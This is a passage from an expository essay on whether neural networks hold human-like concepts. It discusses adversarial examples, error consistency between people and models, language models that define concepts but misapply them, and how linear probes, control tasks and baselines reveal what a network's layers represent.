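This quantity is near zero only when both classifiers are confident in their different answers. The search adjusted the 130 numbers that controlled an image generator rather than the pixels directly, which kept the images from turning into noise. With eight classes, there were 56 ways to assign A and B. The researchers kept three images for each assignment and each pair of classifiers, or 1,008 in total.

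Half of the classes were animals, such as "lion" and "tailed frog", and half were vehicles, such as "garbage truck" and "race car", so in 576 of the images one robust classifier favoured an animal and the other a vehicle. In the panda error, by contrast, both the correct label and the network's label were animals.

Sixty people each chose between the two labels for 168 images, with no time limit, and ten people judged each image. Each classifier matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images designed around it. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

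The design guarantees that the classifiers' scores average 50%, so scores near that level aren't evidence of guessing. The two classifiers being compared always give opposite answers, so whichever label a person picks, one is right and the other wrong. The four scores could still have differed. If one classifier had drawn its boundaries as people do, it would have scored about 86%, as Reznik and colleagues confirmed with simulated participants, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. The result therefore shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the rest. Because the average is fixed, it can't be used to judge how human-like robust classifiers are in general.

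Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images, so their answers could have matched people's every time. On average, a classifier gave the same answer as an individual person 67.3% of the time, and the same answer as another of the 17 classifiers 67.2% of the time. The best classifier matched an individual person 73.2% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

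Even this comparison somewhat favors people. The researchers selected images that robust classifiers label differently, and several of the 17 networks resemble the original four in design and training. They could not select images this way for people. The 14-point gap therefore applies to unusual, deliberately difficult pictures, and would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs. People also had to choose one of two labels, even if neither seemed right.

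Among the 17 classifiers, the more robust ones did not agree with people more often. Adversarial training covers only images within the perturbation budget of a training photograph. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the images in each class look like, as well as which label to give them. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) provides some support for this. Its models that had learned to generate images relied much more on shape in Geirhos and colleagues' test, though the results varied widely between kinds of object. It is still unknown whether such training would also move the boundaries of ImageNet categories closer to ours.

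## What does a wrong answer show about the concept behind it?

An attacker can find a tiny change to almost any photograph that an ordinary classifier labels correctly that will make the classifier fail. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that such classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. They called what training had built a "Potemkin village", a row of false fronts that looks real only from the road, because the classifiers do well on ordinary photographs but fail on images that would hardly ever occur by chance.

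As far as people can tell, everything that makes the animal a panda is the same in both photographs, including its shape, fur and black patches. A system that relied only on those properties would give both the same label. GoogLeNet labeled them differently, so it must have relied on something else. Goodfellow and colleagues add that researchers often use a network's activations to measure how similar two images look. That measure must be flawed if images that look identical can end up in completely different classes.

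This argument shows that something besides the visible panda affected the answer. It leaves open whether the visible panda also had an effect, and whether any internal state of the network picks out pandas.

### Four ways to get "gibbon"

At least four different situations could produce the same wrong label, and each would leave other traces.

| What happened in the network | What else we should find |
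|---|---|
| Nothing in it corresponds to pandas | It also fails on ordinary pandas, or succeeds only through accidents such as the background |
| An internal state registers the panda, but later layers turn it into the wrong label | A probe still detects a panda inside the network while the output is "gibbon" |
| It has a panda category with a different boundary from ours | It also misplaces strange images that nobody designed to fool it |
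| It uses the features people use, plus others that people don't notice | It still recognises pandas when the extra features are missing |

More than one of these can be true of the same network. The wrong label alone doesn't tell us which.

### How much does one error count?

An error is evidence against a concept only if systems with the concept make such errors less often than systems without it. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a network has the concept "panda" and that it doesn't. Suppose also that an attack fools 95% of networks that have the concept and 99% of those that lack it. These figures are invented. After one successful attack, the probability that the network has the concept is

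0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.49

The error has changed our probability that the network has the concept by one percentage point. If we thought only 20% of networks with the concept could be fooled, the same error would bring the probability down to 17%. So the disagreement is about how often a system that has the concept would fail when an attacker can calculate the effect of every pixel. We have no clear case to go by, because nobody can attack a person this way.

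Ten independent errors would lower the probability that a network has a human-like concept from 50% to 40%, but ten attacks on one network all exploit the same weakness, so they provide little more evidence than one.

A network's resistance to the attack would be more informative than its failure. In the first set of figures, 5% of networks with the concept resist and 1% of those without it do, so a network that resists has an 83% chance of having the concept. That figure no longer holds if engineers trained the network to pass this test, because adversarial training might also produce resistance in networks that lack the concept.

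### Knowing and doing

Psychologists have a similar problem with infants and animals, which often know more than their behaviour suggests. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends that people who study networks borrow psychologists' distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when a task calls for that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip despite knowing the past tense of "swim", but an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

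Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore designed a test that only requires babies to look. Infants stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the unsupported object to fall. Tests that avoid a physical limitation can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but this may be because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. Researchers taught sign language instead to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who grew up in a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

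Firestone wants researchers to remove such obstacles when they compare people with networks. They can blur a network's input as the eye does, make people choose from a network's list of labels, or adapt the task to people and networks separately. Adapting the task can change the result. In one experiment, people's accuracy at recognising an object from a small patch of a photograph collapsed once the patch shrank past a certain size, while networks' accuracy on the same patches fell only gradually. The experimenters had chosen the patches to suit people. When another team chose patches to suit a network, its accuracy collapsed just as suddenly, which weakens the first experiment's apparent evidence that people rely on discrete parts and networks do not.

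Some differences between networks and people can't be explained by detail that people can't see or by a restricted list of labels. Nine convolutional networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone considers this failure a real gap in those networks.

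Unlike people, GoogLeNet also has to pick a label from its list after a single pass through its layers. But it is hard to say that these constraints merely hide its competence, because the weights that respond to the attack may be the same ones that recognise pandas. A baby's hands, by contrast, are separate from its expectations about falling objects. If we could dismiss every failure as a slip, no evidence could count against competence, so anyone who thinks that GoogLeNet registered the panda needs a test that shows it did.

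### Following the error through the layers

One such test is to look inside the network while its answer is wrong. Researchers did this in a preliminary experiment with a classifier for 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables, built on CLIP's image encoder. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each property, such as "yellow", "sphere" and "ovaloid" (the shape of a lemon). They then altered a photograph of a lemon step by step until the classifier classified it as a tomato.

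During the attack, the reading for "ovaloid" fell in the last layer and the reading for "sphere" rose, but the "sphere" reading did not change in the first layer or a middle one. When the researchers altered an image of a lemon towards "banana", the reading for "yellow" stayed the same in all three layers, as it should, since both fruits are yellow. If these results hold up, the network represented the lemon correctly in its early layers and went wrong in later ones.

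The evidence is weak, though. The researchers looked at only a few examples, and they doubt whether their probes measure the intended properties. The "sphere" probe worked better in later layers even on unaltered photographs, so a steady reading in the first layer may mean only that the probe could not detect spheres there. The probe may also have learned which fruits are round instead of how to detect roundness, in which case its reading followed the change from lemon to tomato. And a tiny change to the pixels can change the label only if it grows on its way to the output, so we would expect steadier readings in early layers whatever caused the error.

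Gorton and Lewis found that attacks on ResNet18 activate many extra features in its last group of layers. The activations were already abnormal before the output layer, so it is unlikely that the output layer simply misclassified normal activations.

### The category we meant

Even if adversarial errors leave open whether a network has the concept, they show that training on labeled examples need not produce the category people had in mind when they chose the labels. Zack Davis makes this case in his 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. We may think a network has learned to recognise birds when it has really learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace", which leaves out many obvious birds and includes many obvious non-birds.

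Davis describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two very simple categories: points on a sphere of radius 1 and points on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After training on a million examples, the network made no errors on 10 million new points. Yet its boundary was in the wrong place along most of the axes, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres.

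To see how this can happen, suppose the network computes

α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + αₙxₙ²

for a point with coordinates x₁ to xₙ, and answers "inner" if the total is below 1. The squared coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one. To be right everywhere, every weight α must lie between 1/1.69, or 0.59, and 1. But a random point is spread over all the axes, so its total depends almost entirely on the average weight. If the average is 0.8, random points score about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the network gets both right. A weight of 1.2 on one axis does no harm until someone tries the point where that axis meets the inner sphere, which scores 1.2. Random testing would practically never find this point, but an attacker could calculate it.

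Davis worries about future AI systems that use a network to judge which actions are good and then search for the action with the highest score. Such a search resembles an adversarial attack, because it favours unusual inputs that score highly by mistake.

Researchers disagree about whether better training can remove these errors. In a 2018 exchange that Davis quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, predicted that the usual training methods would keep producing "weird squiggles" and that more computing power would not remove them. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems safe, guessed that a network needs more capacity and data to get every altered image right than to get most of them right. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Davis cautiously sides with Christiano, because changes that fool robust networks also tend to change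 what people see. One commenter on the essay objected that adversarial training only treats the symptoms.

Later results partly support both sides. Adversarial training has made classifiers much harder to fool, but the category boundaries of robust networks still differ from people's.

Even one error is strong evidence that the network's category boundaries differ from ours. If a photograph plainly shows a panda and the network labels it a gibbon, its panda category differs from ours for that image. The calculation that gave 49% was about a different claim, that something in the network picks out pandas at all.

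### Do networks and people make the same mistakes?

A large set of errors on images that nobody designed to fool a particular network is more informative, because we can compare it with the errors people make. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured whether two observers tend to get the same images wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should be

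c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares this with the share actually observed:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For example, two observers who are each right 90% of the time should match on 82% of images by chance. If they match on 91%, κ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. A κ of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

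On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system. An answer counted as right only if it named the shape, so the 0.068 partly reflects how often ResNet-50 named the texture instead. But κ between networks and people was also close to zero on line drawings, which contain hardly any texture.

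A low κ suggests that two observers work differently, but a high one doesn't prove that they work alike. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, two computer programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result.

Newer networks make errors more like people's, and part of the remaining difference comes from the input. In most of these experiments, people saw each image for only a fifth of a second, too briefly to take in much fine detail. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the images before giving them to a large version of CLIP, without training it further.

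| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, sharp images | 0.28 | 78% |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 72% |

Blurring closed more than half of the gap. The researchers had chosen the amount of blur that worked best, but a filter based on separate measurements of human eyesight did almost as well, at 0.365. Firestone's argument predicts this kind of result, since the network's weights stayed the same and only the images it received changed. Some of the gain may have come from blurring lowering CLIP's accuracy to the human level, since two observers can have a high κ only if their accuracies are similar.

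The figures for individual networks are also uncertain. A reanalysis in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) found margins of error too wide to separate any network from its neighbours in the ranking, though people still agreed with each other more than with networks. *LAION-C* (2025) reports figures from 0.15 to 0.45 on a newer set of unusual images.

Higher accuracy doesn't reliably make a model's errors more human. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes of everyday objects. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of those shared people's errors as closely as people share one another's. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked highest.

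Error consistency does not measure which wrong answer an observer gives. A near miss such as "gibbon" for a panda is weaker evidence against a concept of animals than "garbage truck" would be, though the difference means little if an attacker chose the label. A network's second and third choices are also informative. In Firestone's example, many networks label a picture of a teapot "golf ball". People answer "teapot", but they would probably rank "golf ball" high too. Likewise, one person shown Michelangelo's *David* might say "man" and another "marble" without seeing it differently.

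### Right definition, wrong use

Unlike image classifiers, language models can explain a concept correctly and then misapply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure with the same Potemkin metaphor that Goodfellow and colleagues used. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

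The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The models failed about 40% of the time at producing and editing examples, and a little over a quarter of the time at recognising them. The paper reports the failure rate for recognising examples as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing would score 1.

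Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a question or two will reveal the mistake. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, a correct definition from a model is much weaker evidence of understanding than the same definition from a person.

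These errors are better evidence than the panda's, because nobody designed an input to cause them and they involve several uses of one concept. They suggest that whatever lets a model define "slant rhyme" does not always guide it when it writes one. But the researchers did not give people the same tasks. Their claim that no person would show this pattern rests on examples, and many students can recite a definition they can't apply.

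The models are also several generations old, and their results varied widely. When asked to judge examples it had produced, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time.

### One failure or many?

Repeating a question in several forms can help to separate a slip from a missing concept. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three variants of each. They asked 18 recent models every version six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their estimated chance of answering all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row, averaged 85.8%.

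If a model lacked a concept that a question required, it should tend to fail all four versions of the question. This rarely happened. Failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others, and when one of the 12 best models failed any of the four, it usually failed just one. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the chance of sixteen correct answers was 80.5%, and it would have been 77.4% if failures on the four versions had been unrelated. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was nearly right, either off by one or wrong in a single part.

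Different models also often failed on the same variant of a question, so the failures were not random. In one set of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but seldom failed on the other three. Something about that variant was hard for models in general, even though it required the same reasoning as the others.

The models also did worst on tasks that people found easy, such as counting objects and reading text in pictures, and almost always got logical deduction right, which was where people did worst. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so the test overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. People answered only the original questions, once each, and got 90.8% right, so we don't know how many of them would have given sixteen correct answers in a row.

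## What does a probe show about a network's internal states?

A network can misclassify a panda as a gibbon even if one of its internal states registers pandas accurately. Researchers can look for such a state with a probe, a simple classifier that takes one layer's activation vectors as input. If the probe can distinguish photographs that show animals from those that don't, the layer carries that information in a form that a simple classifier can read. Of the five claims about concepts, probes most directly test the one about information.

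### Training a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers. To build a probe for "animal", a researcher would:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on many photographs and record one layer's activation vector for each.
3. Label each vector 1 if the photograph showed an animal and 0 if it did not.
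4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the vector.
5. Test the regression on photographs that played no part in the fitting.

The logistic regression gives a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w·h is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Fitting adjusts w and b to raise the probabilities of the correct labels. The weights pick out a direction, and the answer depends only on how far h extends along it. Researchers call this a linear probe, because a flat boundary separates its two answers.

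For example, a layer with just two numbers might produce (3, 1) for a dog, (2, 2) for a cat and (1, 3) for a car. If fitting the probe gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1, then w·h + b for the dog is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probability of "animal" is 0.98. The probability is 0.73 for the cat and 0.12 for the car. A new dog at (2, 0) gets 0.95, so the probe also works on a photograph that was not used to fit it.

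The pixels already contain all this information, so a probe on a later layer measures how easy the information is to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion. Someone on the savannah could use the picture in time to escape, but not a printout of the image file's contents. They trained probes to predict ImageNet's 1,000 labels from different depths of ResNet-50, the image classifier that favoured elephant skin over the shape of a cat:

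| Where the probe reads | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Input | 99% |
| After block 3 of 16 | 88% |
| After block 7 | 76% |
| After block 13 | 51% |
| After block 16 | 31% |

The labels became easier to read with almost every layer, although the training loss is computed only from the last layer's output. Part of this improvement may come from the method, because Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by averaging each filter's outputs over the whole image. Averaging discards information about position that early layers may depend on.

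### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Finding human categories inside an image classifier would not be very surprising, because it learns from labels that people chose. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network takes a position and estimates the likely result and the best next moves, and a separate search procedure uses those estimates to look ahead.

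*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) probed AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts. The researchers treated a concept as any function that turns a position into a number, such as 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they trained a separate probe for each concept at each of 20 layers and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

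Each layer has 16,384 numbers, enough for a probe to find accidental patterns. The researchers therefore added a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. For concepts with a range of values, they scored the probe's predictions ĉ against the true values c:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c̄ is the average value. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

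| Concept | Where a probe could read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score for the position | r² above 0.75 from about layer 10, after 64,000 training steps |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Increasingly well through the whole network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and for imbalance in the pieces | Best in early layers of the trained network, then much worse |
| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Poorly everywhere |
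| Number of each side's pieces | Everywhere, including the input |

For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 steps into a training run of one million. From then on, they rose quickly with depth over the first ten or so layers and then levelled off. AlphaZero adopted the standard opening moves at about the same time, between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the researchers, judged games between successive versions before he saw the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps valued the pieces crudely and the version at 32,000 valued them well. In his view, later versions mostly improved at king safety.

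The researchers also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White too highly, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish extends its search when pieces are being exchanged, so its formula does not need to count such a capture in advance. AlphaZero's network apparently does count it. A probe can therefore score below 1 because the network lacks a concept or because its version of the concept differs from the human one.

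McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something that regularly accompanies it. The probes also do not show whether AlphaZero uses the information they detect, because establishing that requires an intervention.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe has weights of its own and learns from labeled examples, so its accuracy may partly reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect in ELMo, an early language model. Their probes took the activation vector for a word and classified the word into one of 45 parts of speech, such as "plural noun". A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time. But it might have learned to identify each word and output its usual category, even if ELMo did not represent parts of speech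 at all.

Hewitt and Liang therefore gave the same kind of probe a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it for every occurrence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar is no help here, and the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

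| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A non-linear probe has an extra layer between the activation vector and the answer, which lets it draw curved boundaries between categories. With 1,000 units in that layer, the probe learned nonsense labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on grammar is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the layer to 10 units barely reduced that accuracy and made the probe much more selective. The larger probe also tended to mislabel "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, perhaps because it combined one sign that the word was a name with another that it was plural. If so, the probe constructed that category itself instead of finding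 it in ELMo.

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

Control tasks also have a weakness. A probe must tell words apart to memorise a label for each one, and some layers make this easier than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based method of reading out parts of speech reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the network may contribute to a probe's accuracy even when the labels are random. Low selectivity therefore makes a probe's accuracy hard to interpret, but does not show that the network lacks the information.

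The control also has to match the shortcut that a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would help it answer correctly when copied into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state was. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a helpful state above an unhelpful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

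### Comparisons with untrained networks

Another check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, which cannot have learned any concepts. The probe can still do well. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for handwritten digits, the probe's error rate fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers. Random layers mix the pixels into many new combinations, and some of these happen to make the digits easier to separate with a flat boundary.

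Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers were untrained. A linear probe identified 96.3% of parts of speech correctly from the untrained version and 96.6% from ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone showed almost no benefit from training. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. The probe on the untrained version seems to have relied more on recognising individual words.

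McGrath and colleagues used both kinds of baseline in their AlphaZero study. They probed the raw position and the network before training, and for many concepts both scores were low. Probes trained to predict random numbers scored zero everywhere. The study is therefore better evidence than a high score alone that training made the concepts readable.

The number of examples a probe needs also matters. Hewitt and Liang cite work by Zhang and Bowman, who found that trained language models clearly beat untrained ones once the probes had less training data. A probe can learn a general rule from a few hundred sentences if the vectors already reflect it, but to memorise words it needs an example of each. Some researchers therefore use minimum description length probing, which gives a probe a better score for reaching its accuracy with less data or a simpler rule.

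### A probe for "animal"

Suppose we train a linear probe on GoogLeNet's activation vectors for photographs of dogs and cats, labeled "animal", and cars, labeled "not animal". The probe will almost certainly classify new photographs of dogs, cats and cars correctly. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) found in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* that in two similar classifiers, dogs, cats and cars each produced a typical pattern of activations, and the pattern for cats was closer to the one for dogs than to the one for cars.

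If a probe for "animal" succeeded on new dogs, that would tell us little about whether the network has the concept. GoogLeNet's last layer has to separate 1,000 kinds of thing using weighted sums of the vectors just before it, so a probe on those vectors could probably also learn to separate dogs and cars from cats. This grouping is a good control task because it matches no concept anyone has. If a probe learns it as easily as "animal", success on "animal" shows only that the network distinguishes dogs, cats and cars.

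A better test uses kinds of things that were not in the probe's training data. Besides being animals, dogs and cats have fur, four legs and a face, and people often photograph them indoors or on grass, while cars are shiny, angular and usually on a road. We can choose test photographs that separate these properties. Fish and insects are animals without fur, fur rugs have fur but are not animals, and toy animals are shaped like animals but are not alive.

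| Fish and insects | Fur rugs | Toy animals | What the probe probably reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Not animal | Not animal | Something close to "real animal" |
| Animal | Not animal | Animal | The look of an animal, real or not |
| Not animal | Animal | Only the furry ones | Fur |
| Not animal | Not animal | Only those like cats and dogs | The look of a four-legged pet |
| Animal | Animal | Animal | Anything that isn't a car |

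The last row is a serious possibility, because cars were the only things labeled "not animal". Testing on chairs, teapots and trees would show whether it is correct. The toys should include smooth plastic ones as well as plush ones, to avoid pairing shape with fur again. Photographs of animals in car parks and cars on grass would also help.

Real results may not fit the table neatly. Ponde and colleagues found that classifiers responded less consistently to kinds of images they had no label for, such as rangoli, a South Asian floor art. So a probe might classify some fur rugs as animals and others as not animals, simply because GoogLeNet responds inconsistently to rugs.

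*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (Duyck, Costantino and colleagues, 2024) studied objects made to look like animals, such as cuddly toys and a butterfly-shaped rattle. It is not obvious whether a network should group these with animals or with objects. Earlier brain scans had shown that a high-level visual area in people responds to them much as it does to animals. The researchers measured how much an older classifier's outputs differed between pairs of images, on a scale where the average pair scores 1. The animal-shaped objects averaged 0.77 from ordinary objects and 1.18 from animals, so the network grouped them with objects. Further training to separate animals from objects, with no toys among the examples, increased their distance from animals to 1.62. Only training that explicitly counted the toys as animals brought them closer,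 to 0.53.

The network's answer matched what people say, which is that a cuddly toy is not an animal, but it didn't match how the human visual system groups things. A researcher has to decide which of these the probe is meant to find before looking at the results for toys.

The word "animal" also covers other properties. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* lists five that researchers have studied: being alive, looking like an animal, being able to move, having agency and being unpredictable. The test set could include trees, which are alive but stay where they are, and robot vacuum cleaners, which move but are not alive.

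Even well-chosen photographs differ in texture and colour as well as in what they show. *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* (Boger and Firestone, 2026) avoided this problem by testing people on visual anagrams, single images that look like an animal one way up and an object another way. The same images could test a probe. If the probe's answer changed correctly between animal and object when an image was rotated, colour and most of the texture could not explain the change. A probe might still fail this test only because the network processes rotated images poorly.

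It is safer to train the probe on some kinds of examples and test it on others than to put fish, rugs and toys all into the training set. Including them all would force the probe to find a direction that fits them all, but each exception we add makes it harder to tell whether the category comes from the network or from the probe.

### Does the reading hold in new circumstances?

Recent work on language models shows that a probe can fail badly outside its training conditions. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked whether the language model Gemma 3 has a direction in its activations that represents whether an answer is factual. They gave the model yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and recorded its activations as it processed each possible answer. They then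 trained a linear probe to separate correct from incorrect answers, and it worked well on new questions.

The researchers then put a short exchange before the questions, in which a user declared it "opposite day" and the model gave two reversed answers. The probe now rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. It had apparently found something closer to "the answer the model is expected to give", which normally goes together with truth, so the probe had the same problem as in the fur example.

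When the researchers included opposite-day questions in the training set, they found a direction that separated true from false in both settings. They tested it by replaying whole conversations to the model, including one about whether it was conscious and one in which it ended up calling itself a god. To summarise the readings, they used a margin:

margin = Σ [ φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer) ]

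where φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q. A positive margin means that the probe still ranks true answers higher overall. For general science questions the margin stayed positive, but for questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative. A science-fiction story presented plainly as a story had a much weaker effect.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations may change with the role that a conversation cues it to play. The direction would then still represent what counts as true, but only within that role. Or the direction may never have represented truth, and the opposite-day examples removed only one of the features that usually accompany truth. The probe's readings fit both explanations.

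Other probes have similar limits. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. The probes generalized fairly well to new datasets in the same domain, especially in mathematics, but not reliably across domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) raises the same concern about probes for detecting deception, which may learn quirks of their training dataset.

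### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be there in a form the probe cannot detect. For example, a layer might output two numbers, either (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for animals and either (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for everything else. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe does no better than chance on balanced examples. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every animal and −1 for everything else.

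A non-linear probe could learn this rule, but it might also learn the task itself. In practice, the extra power often makes little difference. *PoolBench* (2026) compared linear and non-linear probes on three language models. Both kinds detected the easy concepts almost perfectly but stayed near chance on the hard ones. This makes it less likely that the hard concepts were present in a slightly more complicated form, though a different probe or more data might still find them.

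The penalty on a probe's weights can also make the probe miss information that a layer contains. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a layer that marks a possible queen capture at the square where the queen stands. A probe with only a few non-zero weights would cover the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the rest. The choice of layer also matters, because imbalance in the pieces could be read from AlphaZero's earlier layers but left little trace in its last ones.

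Some information is also much more prominent in a network's activations than other information, for reasons that have little to do with its importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 ones and zeros. The networks had to report the value of one particular entry and whether the number of ones among four other entries was odd. They did both perfectly on new lists. But in the layer just before the output, the value of the single entry, which was the easier feature, accounted for more than half of the variation in the activations, while whether the number of ones was odd accounted for only about 5%.

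The network's own output layer reads both features with weighted sums, so a linear probe with enough data could read both too. A probe with few examples or strong regularization might find only the easy one, as might a method that looks for the largest patterns of variation. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two, so the order of learning explained part of it. A feature present in 10% of the lists also took up less of the variation than an equally difficult one present in half.

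The same researchers trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of objects. Colour was the most prominent feature inside plain convolutional networks and shape inside ResNets, although both kinds had learned all three. So even if colour is easier to find than shape in a network's activations, the network may have learned shape just as well.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which is a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. It proves that a system can compute with information, such as information about animals, at every step even though no simple probe can read it. The method is too slow for most purposes, and nothing suggests that ordinary training produces it.

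Whether a probe succeeds affects how researchers explain a model's mistakes. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compares probes with the models' own answers about road scenes and distinguishes failures of perception from failures of cognition. If a well-controlled probe can read which way a pedestrian is facing and the model still answers wrongly, the information was available inside the model. If the probe also fails, the model may not have registered the direction, or may have stored it in a form the probe could not read.

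## How can one test whether a network uses what a probe finds?

To find out whether a network uses certain information, researchers change the internal state that carries it and check whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. A probe cannot show this, because a layer can carry information that no later layer uses. In an earlier example, the direction for "animal" was (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the network computes the score for some label with the weights (0.8, −0.6, 2). Moving one unit along the animal direction changes that score by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the score does not depend on "animal", even if a probe can read it perfectly from this layer.

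Information that a network doesn't use can be there for ordinary reasons. It may be left over from an earlier layer that used it. Or the network may use something that usually accompanies the property, such as fur, and a probe for "animal" picks up both.

### Three ways to change a state

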